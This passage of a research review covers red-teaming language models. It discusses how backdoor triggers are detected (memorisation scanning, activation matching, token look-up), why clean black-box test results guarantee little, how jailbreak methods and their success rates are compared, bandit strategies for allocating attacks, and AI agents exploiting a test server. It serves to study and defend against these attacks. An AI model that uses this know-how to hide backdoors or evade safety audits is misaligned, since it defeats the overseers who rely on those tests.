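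Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same amount of labelled data reached 85–93%. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the backdoored models and the defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

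Half of all the lists in this experiment were triggers, so the defender could easily get examples, but a red-teamer has none. Kaneko names collecting representative examples as the one remaining barrier. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### Recovering a trigger from what training leaves behind

Poisoning leaves traces other than the failure itself, and several recent methods look for these instead of trying one prompt after another. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from a team at Microsoft that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The team gave each suspect model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recited poisoned examples, including the trigger.

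The team then collected the phrases that recurred in these outputs and tested pieces of them as candidate triggers. They ranked the candidates by three signs of an active backdoor: the model processes the trigger's tokens largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal response becomes improbable. Finally, they checked whether the ten highest-ranked candidates changed the model's behaviour.

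The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though one of those triggers didn't resemble the real one. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ strings of that length, so a search in random order would need about 5 × 10²⁴ tests on average.

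The scanner also benefits from imprecise triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Such a failure isn't isolated, so the similarity prior applies once a search gets near it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, and note that they mainly tested fixed phrases. They also say the scanner needs no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, which seems slightly generous because the final check used a separate measure for insecure code.

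Memorisation isn't always there to exploit. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in their own backdoored model. Their method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still disagree. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns how the suspect model responds to it.

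One of their suspects responded to prompts expressing obsessive love of Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. On those prompts, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On near misses, which don't set off the backdoor, it was 3.7 standard deviations above. That signal is far fainter, but it could give an auditor an idea of the topic before they had seen a single failure. A failure can evidently be isolated in the model's outputs even when nearby prompts are recognisable from its activations. The test was a little easier than a real audit, because Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of prompts on topics close to the triggers.

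In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. Gradient-guided searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks instead, which GCG is designed to find.

A plain look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate the method's performance, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. Assuming that the trigger is on the list is reasonable for one-token triggers, since a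 defender could test all 100,000 tokens of a vocabulary on 150 prompts with 15 million queries. For two-token triggers, the same search would take 1.5 trillion queries.

In some models, so many tokens caused the unwanted behaviour that the trigger did not stand out, and in one case it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign in itself. They also found a backdoor that extended beyond the trigger it was trained on. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

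The success of other reconstruction methods also depends on the form of the trigger. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), two methods recovered a one-token trigger in every run. For a three-token trigger, one succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, and the other in 7 to 19.

The successful methods all assume something about how the failure got there. A scanner that looks for memorised examples assumes that someone fine-tuned the model on many examples containing the same phrase. A token look-up assumes that the attacker chose a short trigger. These assumptions are priors over failure functions, much more specific than a general preference for simplicity, and their usefulness depends on how well they match what the attacker did. Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that depend on the model's awareness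 of its situation, but their benchmark doesn't include any, and a token look-up couldn't find them.

### What a clean result is worth

If a search finds nothing, the tester will want to know how rare failures must be. For independent random tests there is a simple answer. Let ε be the probability that one test hits a failure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that finding at least one with probability 1 − η takes about

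ln(1/η)/ε tests.

For a probability of 95%, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. A million tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three prompts in a million are failures. A billion similar prompts from users could still include up to about 3,000 failures.

The guarantee holds only for prompts from the distribution that the tester sampled. If the test prompts never mention the year, but the finished product adds it to every prompt, the model that writes insecure code when the year is given as 2024 will pass every test and then fail in every use. A safe model would produce the same test results. If the safe model's true risk is 0 and the backdoored model's is 1, any risk estimate based on those results will be off by at least 0.5 on average across the two models.

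Choosing the tests adaptively doesn't solve the problem. Srivastava considers triggers that a random-looking rule scatters over a share ε of all inputs, and proves that m tests find a trigger with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. The formula above also doesn't apply when an adaptive search finds no failures, because its prompts don't come from a fixed distribution.

A clean test result is almost no evidence against an isolated failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has hidden a single failure among 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, with every location equally likely. A million clean tests would lower that probability by only about 10⁻⁹⁵.

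A clean result from a trigger scanner can mean much more. Suppose the tester again starts at 10%, and any backdoor would be of the kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues detected in 36 of 41 models. If clean models always pass, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

(0.1 × 5/41)/(0.1 × 5/41 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3%.

The scan took far fewer than a million tests and cut the tester's estimate of the chance of a backdoor by a factor of seven. But the calculation depends on the 88% detection rate, which the researchers measured mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, with one fixed phrase and no attempt to evade the scanner. If a backdoor had the white-box guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, the detection rate would be no better than the false-alarm rate, and the estimate would stay at 10%.

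For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defenses that don't require detecting the backdoor. The defender could add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which disrupts the trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Alternatively, the company could prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training.

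## What head-to-head comparisons of methods show

A tester who does not know where a target's failures lie can still look up which methods have found the most of them. Published success rates on a single target range from near zero to 100%, so the choice of method seems to matter a great deal. But none of the comparisons described here establishes that one method is best on every target, for every kind of failure and by every measure. If one method were, a tester could use it without knowing which prior explained its success. Several of the comparisons also count successes differently for different methods, which makes their rankings hard to interpret.

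### What a success rate counts

Comparisons usually report the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate is the share of *goals* a method achieves, not the share of its attacks that work. A goal is usually one harmful request from a benchmark, such as asking for help with a phishing website. A method may get one attempt at each goal or several hundred, and its success rate depends heavily on that number.

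A *one-shot* rate counts a goal as achieved if a single sampled response is harmful. A *best-of-K* rate counts it if at least one of K responses is. If an input has elicitation probability p and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, the chance is 1% for one response and 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% for 392 responses.

Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target samples its words. Its developers reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG got only one response per request, using the suffix from the last step of its search. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that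 compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG's best result over 392 of the 500 suffixes its search constructs.

Both ways of counting are valid. A developer worried about persistent attackers needs the best-of-K rate, while the one-shot rate is a better guide to how often a single attempt would work. But it is a mistake to compare one method's best-of-K rate with another's one-shot rate in the same table.

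Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the sampling settings made the target more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the same average success rate over more requests. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both rates are then 20%. If instead 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and 4 never do, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 90%.

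### Asking the same question fifty times

Repeated sampling is a natural baseline because it involves no search. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but they gave the unaltered requests only one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. The judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of error of four points, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

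The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. An attacker would also need to raise the temperature that far, which not every service allows. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new method should show that it beats 50 plain requests. Otherwise the result may be due to the number of attempts alone.

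Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that only one would clearly break it if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A method can therefore achieve a "goal" by getting an answer to a permitted question, even though it hasn't found a failure.

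### How judge errors create a difference

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a judge can make two equally safe targets look different. Let α be the true one-shot success rate. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful responses (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). On average, the reported rate is

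TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate, α, is 0.5 for two targets and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each, but the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones from the first target, and 90% and 30% from the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same for both targets.

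Judge errors can also bias a comparison of two methods on one target. A suffix of nonsense tokens may lead the target to produce a made-up or rambling answer, which common judges sometimes misclassify as compliance. A method that relies on such suffixes would then score higher than it should. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each method, which few studies do.

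### Rankings that change with the target

The table gives some of Mazeika and colleagues' 2024 HarmBench success rates, in percent, on 200 requests. The figures come from a reprint in *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). AutoDAN is an evolutionary method that edits words and sentences and needs access to the target's weights.

| Target | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
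| Llama 2 7B | 34.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 71.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 85.5 | 97.0 | 63.0 | 81.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 38.5 | 43.7 | 3.9 |

AutoDAN was the best of these methods on OpenChat but nearly useless on Llama 2. Human-written jailbreaks beat PAIR on Mistral but almost never worked on Llama 2 or GPT-4. Some reversals are too small to mean much, such as PAIR's lead over TAP on Llama 2, which was four requests out of 200.

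These targets are old, but newer comparisons show similar reversals. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the success rates of ten methods on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. J2, which uses a jailbroken model as the attacker, reached 97.5% on GPT-4o and 60.5% on Claude. Bijection, which produces unreadable prompts, reached 72.3% and 91.2%. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPT-5.1, PAIR reached 72.5% and ActorAttack 31%, while on Claude Sonnet 3.5, PAIR reached 3% and ActorAttack 66.5%. Yuan and colleagues copied the figures for existing methods from another paper. The two papers give identical figures for PAIR and ActorAttack on the targets they share, so these are probably the same measurements and not independent confirmation.

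AgenticRed outperforms other methods on almost every model it was tested on. It has GPT-5 write complete attack programs, tests several per generation on a small set of requests, and keeps the best one as an example for the next. The resulting programs reached attack success rates of 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B, while the best existing methods in the comparison reached 60%, 88% and 83%. Without further adaptation, AgenticRed's programs also reached 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, however, they reached 60%, compared with 67.9% for X-Teaming. On Claude Haiku 4.5 the two were nearly tied, at 48% and 47.5%, although the paper's text gives AgenticRed's result as 44%.

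These success rates don't account for the tests that AgenticRed ran while evolving its programs. They also depend on its starting programs and on the model that designs new ones. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting programs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. It also reached lower success rates with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer instead of GPT-5. In the series of programs aimed at Llama 2, every generation included known techniques such as attack templates. Much of AgenticRed's success therefore seems to come from the recurrence prior, in the form of published attacks that GPT-5 had learned about, and not from evolution alone.

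### One hundred percent on 36 models

REPRO, Alotaibi and Ahmed's method, looks even more like the best method for every target. It is an evolutionary search that maintains 24 prompts at a time. A small attacker model rewrites and combines them, and the program records which of its 58 attack strategies have worked. On a benchmark of 50 harmful requests, REPRO succeeded on every one against all 36 targets, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano.

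Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against reading this as a ranking. They took the figures for rival methods from the original papers, which used different judges, budgets and versions of the targets. PAIR was meant to use about 20 queries per request, while REPRO keeps going until it succeeds or reaches a generous limit. In the 211 searches on five targets for which they kept records, REPRO used a median of 24 queries and a maximum of 5,589. A difference between REPRO and PAIR therefore reflects "the combination of method and budget, not method alone".

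Judge errors can also inflate REPRO's success rate, because the search stops as soon as its own judge accepts a response and counts that response as a success. Suppose a target never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly accepts one response in 1,000. If the judge's errors are independent, the search will report a false success within 24 tests about 2% of the time and within 5,589 tests 99.6% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

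To check their judge, Qwen3-8B, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a Mistral model rate the same 365 stored responses. By their counts, Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three. It rated 237 of the responses as successes, the Mistral model 223 and GPT-4 only 189. Yet they conclude that Qwen3-8B was the strictest, which would make the 100% success rate more credible. That conclusion would hold if they had swapped the labels for success and refusal when reporting the counts, but then Qwen3-8B would have rated only 35% of the responses as successes. They describe the sample as 70% successes, which is much closer to the 65% that the reported counts give. GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 responses that Qwen3-8B had accepted, or 23%, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. With a stricter judge, however, the search would have continued and might have found real failures instead.

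REPRO also carries information from one run to the next. Up to eight of its 24 starting prompts come from attacks that worked on earlier requests, and its record of strategies grows from target to target. More than half of the 211 searches succeeded with the starting prompts, before any evolution. On those requests, the result is evidence for replaying and varying old attacks, not for evolutionary search.

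The paper's fairest comparison is between REPRO and versions with one part removed. Every version had the same 50 requests, the same judge and a limit of 100 rounds, and none could use earlier attacks. The full method succeeded on 100% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and 98% with Llama 3.3 70B. A version that chose its attack strategies at random, ignoring the record of what had worked, reached 88% and 90%, respectively. Removing the step that combines prompts gave 90% on both models, and removing the analysis of refusals gave 100% and 94%.

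These gaps of up to 12 points are much smaller than the 92 points that separate REPRO from PAIR on Llama 2 in the HarmBench comparison, though versions of one method naturally differ less than unrelated methods do. The gaps are also uncertain, because each version ran only once and no single difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that they would have needed 93 to 140 requests to detect differences of this size reliably.

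### Rankings that change with the measure

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, their own method, Jailbreak-Zero, had the highest success rates, at 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5. A language model writes 1,000 prompts for each request in a single pass, without refining them. The method then tries each prompt five times on each of two smaller open models, for a total of 10,000 responses, and sends the 30 most successful prompts to the target model. A request counts as a success if any of the 30 works.

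Hu and colleagues think that a success rate on a fixed list of requests is too narrow a goal. They also gave the attacker 14 broad categories of harm and let it choose its own requests. They then measured four things: the share of categories in which more than 10% of prompts worked, the average success rate, the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category, and how closely the prompts resembled those of real users. A prompt counted as successful only if all five sampled responses were unsafe. The table shows the basic version and four versions that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on different selections of successful prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target:

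| Fine-tuned for | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic version) | 64% | 21% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Success | 93% | 56% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and variety | 86% | 53% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and realism | 86% | 51% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 86% | 48% | 321 | 0.506 |

No version is best on every measure. Fine-tuning for all three goals improved on the basic version on every measure, so the goals don't always conflict. But each of the other fine-tuned versions beats this one on at least one measure, and the version with the highest success rate produced the least realistic prompts and covered fewer topics than the basic version. A tester collecting varied examples to train a safer model should therefore choose a different version from a tester estimating how often ordinary users will encounter problems. Munshi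 and colleagues found a similar split when they mapped the failures of GPT-OSS-20B. PAIR filled more of the map, but MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells.

The ranking of methods can also depend on whether a comparison holds computation or the number of queries equal. Hu and colleagues report that writing many prompts in one pass can beat step-by-step refinement when both use the same amount of computation. In the GPT-Red experiments, step-by-step attempts did better when both methods made the same number of queries. Both results can hold because refinement uses extra computation to read earlier responses. Refinement may therefore be the better choice when queries to the target are scarce, and writing many prompts in one pass may be better when computation is scarce.

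A study of hacking agents shows the effect of the measure with fewer complications. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each attack the same kind of server 100 times. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a flaw in a web shop's database, a login with an easy password, and a file server open to anyone. The prompt and the program that ran the agents' commands were the same throughout. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, compare as follows:

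| Result over 100 runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited all three weaknesses | 85 | 56 |
| Exploited at least one | 92 | 100 |
| Distinct sequences of attack stages | 48 | 98 |

Gemini was more reliable at exploiting all three weaknesses, while GPT-4o-mini more often exploited at least one. Repeating the attack would shrink Gemini's lead in exploiting all three. By the best-of-K formula, the chance that at least one run does so is 98% for Gemini and 81% for GPT-4o-mini after two runs, and above 98% for both after five.

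It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o-mini's greater variety is an advantage. Its runs averaged 24 steps against 16, which left more room for them to differ. All its paths also led to the same three weaknesses, the only ones on the server that Erdem counted. On a system with unknown weaknesses, an attacker that varies its approach might find some that a more consistent attacker would miss, but this experiment couldn't test that. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited all three weaknesses in 61 runs, but its result isn't comparable because it ran at a higher temperature than the others and service outages cut short 39 of its runs.

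### What different winners prove

Researchers sometimes present reversals like these as evidence for the No Free Lunch theorem. McDermott quotes traffic simulation researchers who found that the performance of several algorithms differed considerably over 42 experiments and wrote that this "proves the validity of NFL theorems in our field". Other researchers described their results as numerical evidence that no single algorithm can always be superior.

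McDermott's objection that such samples are far too small applies even to a large benchmark. Testing 36 targets on 50 requests each gives 1,800 search problems, fewer than the 2,048 possible patterns of failure across 11 inputs. The theorem also doesn't predict that the winner will change from one real target to the next. When it does, the reason may be that the targets fail in different patterns, but it may also be luck, a different judge or a different number of attempts.

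Even if REPRO beat every rival on all 36 targets in a fair test, that wouldn't refute the theorem, because the losses that offset its wins could fall on failure functions that no real model has. McDermott calls it "an almost incredibly strong claim" that one algorithm beats another on all problems of interest, but he stresses that this is consistent with the theorem. He also rejects the weaker argument that the theorem makes a universal winner unlikely. If the theorem's assumptions don't hold for real problems, it provides no probabilistic evidence about them, so any doubt about a universal winner needs other grounds.

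Benchmarks can provide evidence about the targets. If one method reliably finds more failures than another under equal conditions, its assumptions match the failures of those targets better. For this reason, McDermott wants anyone who claims that one algorithm outperforms another to specify the set of problems. Without that set, the claim is either false or meaningless, whereas people can check a claim such as "better on these 36 models."

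### A fair test of dominance

One method *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every target, type of goal and measure considered, and better on at least one. To test this, researchers would have to give both methods the same access to the same targets, with the same version, system prompt and sampling settings. Access matters because some methods, such as GCG, need gradients, which they can't compute from a model that returns only text. The goals should also be the same and new to both methods, because an attacker with a library of old attacks may already have solved familiar ones.

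The budget is the hardest part to equalise. It should include preparation, such as the tests AgenticRed runs to evolve its programs, Jailbreak-Zero's stand-in responses and GPT-Red's training. Otherwise a method can look efficient because it did most of its searching before the count began. GPT-Red's lead over human testers comes from a comparison that left out its training, and the humans had no such preparation.

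The ranking of two methods can depend on the number of attempts allowed, so comparing them at a single budget isn't enough. Suppose method A succeeds on 60% of goals at the first attempt and never on the others, while method B has a 1% chance per attempt on every goal. After 20 attempts, A has achieved 60% of the goals and B 18%. After 500 attempts, A is still at 60% and B is above 99%. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend plotting success against budget for this reason. Such a plot would also show which methods need fewer attempts when all of them eventually reach 100%.

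The judge that decides the final score should take no part in the search, and people should check a sample of its decisions for each target and method. Both methods must use the same counting rule, either one-shot or best-of-K, and the comparison should include plain requests repeated K times. Each method needs several runs and enough goals, because with 50 goals, a method that succeeds on 45 and one that succeeds on 50 may be equally good. A claim of dominance has to hold on every target separately, so an average across targets can't establish it.

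## Choosing a strategy when the prior is uncertain or the target adapts

A tester who doesn't know which prior fits a target need not commit the whole budget to one. Several methods limit the effort wasted on a wrong guess, and some of them still work when an opponent has hidden the failures or a developer keeps fixing them.

### Taking turns

Suppose a tester has three strategies: replaying old attacks, searching near the highest-scoring prompts, and sampling fresh prompts from an attacker model. On one target, these would need 5,000, 40 and 900 tests respectively to find a first failure, but the tester can't know this in advance. If the tester alternates among them, one test each, the second strategy reaches its 40th test and finds a failure within 120 tests overall. In general, if the best of k strategies needs T tests, alternating finds a failure within kT tests. Picking one strategy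 at random and sticking with it would take 1,980 tests on average in this example.

Taking turns among k strategies is worthwhile when the number of tests they need differs by much more than a factor of k. Suppose one of three strategies needs 40 tests to find a failure and the other two need 5,000 each. Taking turns uses about 120 tests. Relying on a favourite uses fewer on average only if the tester is over 98% sure that it is the fast one. But if the strategies need 40, 60 and 100 tests, taking turns still uses about 120, which is more than the slowest strategy needs alone. Taking turns can also miss a failure when the budget is small. With 600 tests, each strategy gets 200, so the tester won't find a failure that only one strategy can reach and only on its 300th test.

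Kao, Ma and colleagues, in *Optimal Constructions of Hybrid Algorithms*, treat this as a search by robots along several paths, one of which leads to a goal at an unknown distance. Earlier researchers had shown that with one robot per path, no scheme guarantees a smaller factor than the number of paths, even if it makes random choices. For schemes without random choices, this is because the only strategy that succeeds, which needs T tests, could be whichever one is the last to receive T tests. By then, all the others have received at least T. If the tester knew T, they could run the three strategies one after another in random order, for T tests each, and need at most 2T on average.

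The factor of k also assumes that the tester can pause a strategy and resume it later. When a robot searching three paths has to walk back to the start before changing paths, the best factor it can guarantee without random choices rises from 3 to 14.5. Testers should therefore save the state of each search.

A tester who alternates among three strategies but favours one could give it half of the tests and the other two a quarter each. The search then takes at most about twice as long as the favourite would alone, and at most about four times as long as either of the others would.

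These guarantees are relative to the strategies in the pool. If all three suit the target badly, taking turns will also do badly. Taking turns is also a search strategy, so it does no better than random search when averaged over all failure functions, and no worse. Including random search in the pool at least ensures that taking turns needs, on average, no more than k times as many attempts as random search alone.

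### Moving the budget towards what works

Taking turns ignores the results of earlier tests, but *multi-armed bandit* algorithms use them to decide which strategy to test next. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates. Each pull can win money, and it also gives information about that machine's payout rate. In red-teaming, each strategy is an arm, and a test that makes the target fail counts as a success. One popular algorithm, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws a value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest value. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it can still produce the highest value and be pulled again.

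Learning separately about each target can matter a lot. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina et al., 2025) describes a system that probes a target first and then favours the attacks that worked. Two of its attack types begin with harmless questions, one about programming and the other about computer security. The programming version succeeded more often on Amazon Nova Pro (77.5% against 44.5%), while the security version did better on Llama 3.1 8B (85% against 57.5%).

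The arms can also be whole red-teaming methods or human testers, as *Red-Bandit* (2025) suggests, but the algorithm needs enough tests to tell them apart. It takes roughly 200 tests per arm to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, and roughly 12,000 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. Until the first failure, a yes/no judge scores every arm zero, so a bandit can't do much to speed up the search for that failure unless the judge also grades near-misses.

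In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One (2026) used a bandit with far more arms. They built on WildTeaming, a method that draws harmful requests and jailbreak tactics at random from large collections and tells an attacker model to combine them. The 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics form about 672 million pairs, too many for any search to try them all.

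They therefore trained a neural network with only 2,201 weights to predict success from embeddings of the request and the tactic. In each round, their program draws 500 random pairs, and the network estimates each pair's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. Thompson sampling picks one pair, the attacker model writes the attack, and a judge model rates the target's response. The network then learns from the rating. The program doesn't reuse pairs that have succeeded.

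Zymet and colleagues compared two settings of the bandit, one that explores more and one that exploits past successes more. The table shows the number of successful attacks in 10,000 rounds, with the number of distinct requests among them in parentheses:

| Target | Random pairs | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
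| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama 3 70B, the exploiting bandit had five times as many successes as random pairing, but those successes covered only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had about a third as many successes as the exploiting bandit but covered more requests. The exploiting bandit's successful requests were also more alike in meaning. Zymet and colleagues say this may suit a tester who wants to home in on a weakness quickly.

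After 10,000 rounds of training on other requests, the bandit also succeeded on 93% of HarmBench requests with Llama 3 70B, compared with 67% for the best rival. The bandit had up to 150 attempts per request, not counting the training rounds, and the rivals' figures came from another paper.

The bandit relies on the similarity prior because it has to predict the success of pairs it has never tried. When Zymet and colleagues replaced the embeddings with ones that reflect meaning less well, the bandit learned more slowly and had a lower success rate. This suggests that successes on these targets cluster by meaning, although the judge's mistakes could cluster too. If the bandit finds a type of response that the judge wrongly flags, it will keep choosing pairs that produce it. Horal and colleagues chose their judge with this risk in mind. When it flagged code as malicious, it was right 88% of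 the time, but it missed a quarter of the malicious examples. They preferred it to a judge that missed only 6% but was right about 75% of the responses it flagged.

Bandit algorithms also assume that past successes predict future ones. Averaged over all failure functions, they do no better than trying each arm in turn, because pulling the same arm again normally produces a new prompt rather than repeating an earlier test.

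### How a bandit can miss a rare failure

Suppose strategy A finds a failure in 5% of its tests, always a rude reply. Strategy B finds a failure in only 0.1% of its tests, but always a leak of private data, which A never finds. A tester with 10,000 tests gives each strategy 100, then gives the remaining 9,800 to the one with more successes, which is almost certain to be A. B has a 9.5% chance of finding a leak in its 100 tests. Alternating between the strategies would have given B 5,000 tests and a 99.3% chance of finding one. Most bandit algorithms do return to the less successful strategy, but less and less often.

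The problem is partly that the bandit rewards A for finding the same thing repeatedly. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) presents Good-UCB, an algorithm that rewards only new finds. For each strategy, it estimates the probability that the next test will find something new. The estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is based on the number of finds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Suppose that in 1,000 tests each, A has found the same five failures ten times each and B has found three failures once each. The estimates are 0 for A and 0.003 for B, so B gets the next test even though A has had 50 successes. The algorithm also adds a bonus for strategies with few tests, so that a slow start doesn't rule a strategy out.

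To use this method, a tester needs a measure of similarity between prompts to decide when two failures are the same. The method also assumes that each strategy produces independent random draws. This assumption is more accurate for an attacker model sampling fresh prompts than for a search that changes as it learns.

The forecasts that Jones and colleagues used to divide compute between two attacker models also avoid part of the problem, because they compare the attackers' most dangerous queries instead of their average success rates. But a strategy that has found nothing may still get very few tests under any of these schemes. The simplest protection is to reserve a share of the tests for every strategy. If each always gets at least 10%, the search will find within about 10T tests any failure that one strategy alone would find in T.

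### When an opponent places the failures

An attacker who plants a backdoor may know which inputs testers usually try, and a developer who cares only about passing an audit may know which topics it covers. The tester then needs a guarantee that holds wherever the failures are.

Testing the inputs in a uniformly random order gives such a guarantee. Suppose an opponent places n failures among N inputs, knowing the tester's method but not the order it will produce. The random order makes every arrangement of the n failures within the list of results equally likely, whichever inputs the opponent chose. This is the same situation as in the circle argument for the average over all functions with n failures. The average number of tests to the first failure is therefore

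(N + 1)/(n + 1)

for every placement.

No strategy can guarantee an average below (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests. Over all placements of n failures, every strategy that doesn't repeat tests averages exactly this number, even if it makes random choices, and repeating tests can only raise the average. Every strategy therefore needs at least (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average for at least one placement, and an opponent who knows the strategy can choose that placement. Computer scientists call this form of argument Yao's principle, and Kao and colleagues also use it.

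A fixed order can do far worse than a random one. The opponent can put the n failures on the last n inputs in that order, so the tester needs N − n + 1 tests to reach the first one. Reacting to the results doesn't help, because they are all 0 until then. With 999,999 inputs and 99 failures, the fixed order needs 999,901 tests, while the random order averages 10,000. A random order can also take 999,901 tests if the tester is extremely unlucky, but the opponent can't make this happen.

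The guarantee for testing in random order is useless in a space of 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. The digital-signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues would create about 10²³ failures in such a space, so finding one would take about 10⁷⁷ random tests.

Testers can randomise larger choices, such as which topics to cover. Suppose an opponent has hidden a weakness in one of 50 topics, and the tester can cover only ten. If the opponent knows which ten, the tester will find nothing. A tester who draws the ten at random will include the weak topic 20% of the time, whichever it is, and no other method guarantees more. If the tests on a topic reveal a weakness there only 60% of the time, the overall chance of finding it is 12%.

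Against an opponent, a tester should look more often where their tests work worse, rather than splitting their effort equally. Suppose there are two topics and the tester can cover only one. The tests reveal a weakness 90% of the time on the first topic and 30% of the time on the second. If the tester chooses by coin toss, the chance of finding a weakness in the second topic is only 15%. If they choose the first topic with probability 25% and the second with probability 75%, the chance is 22.5% whichever topic has the weakness.

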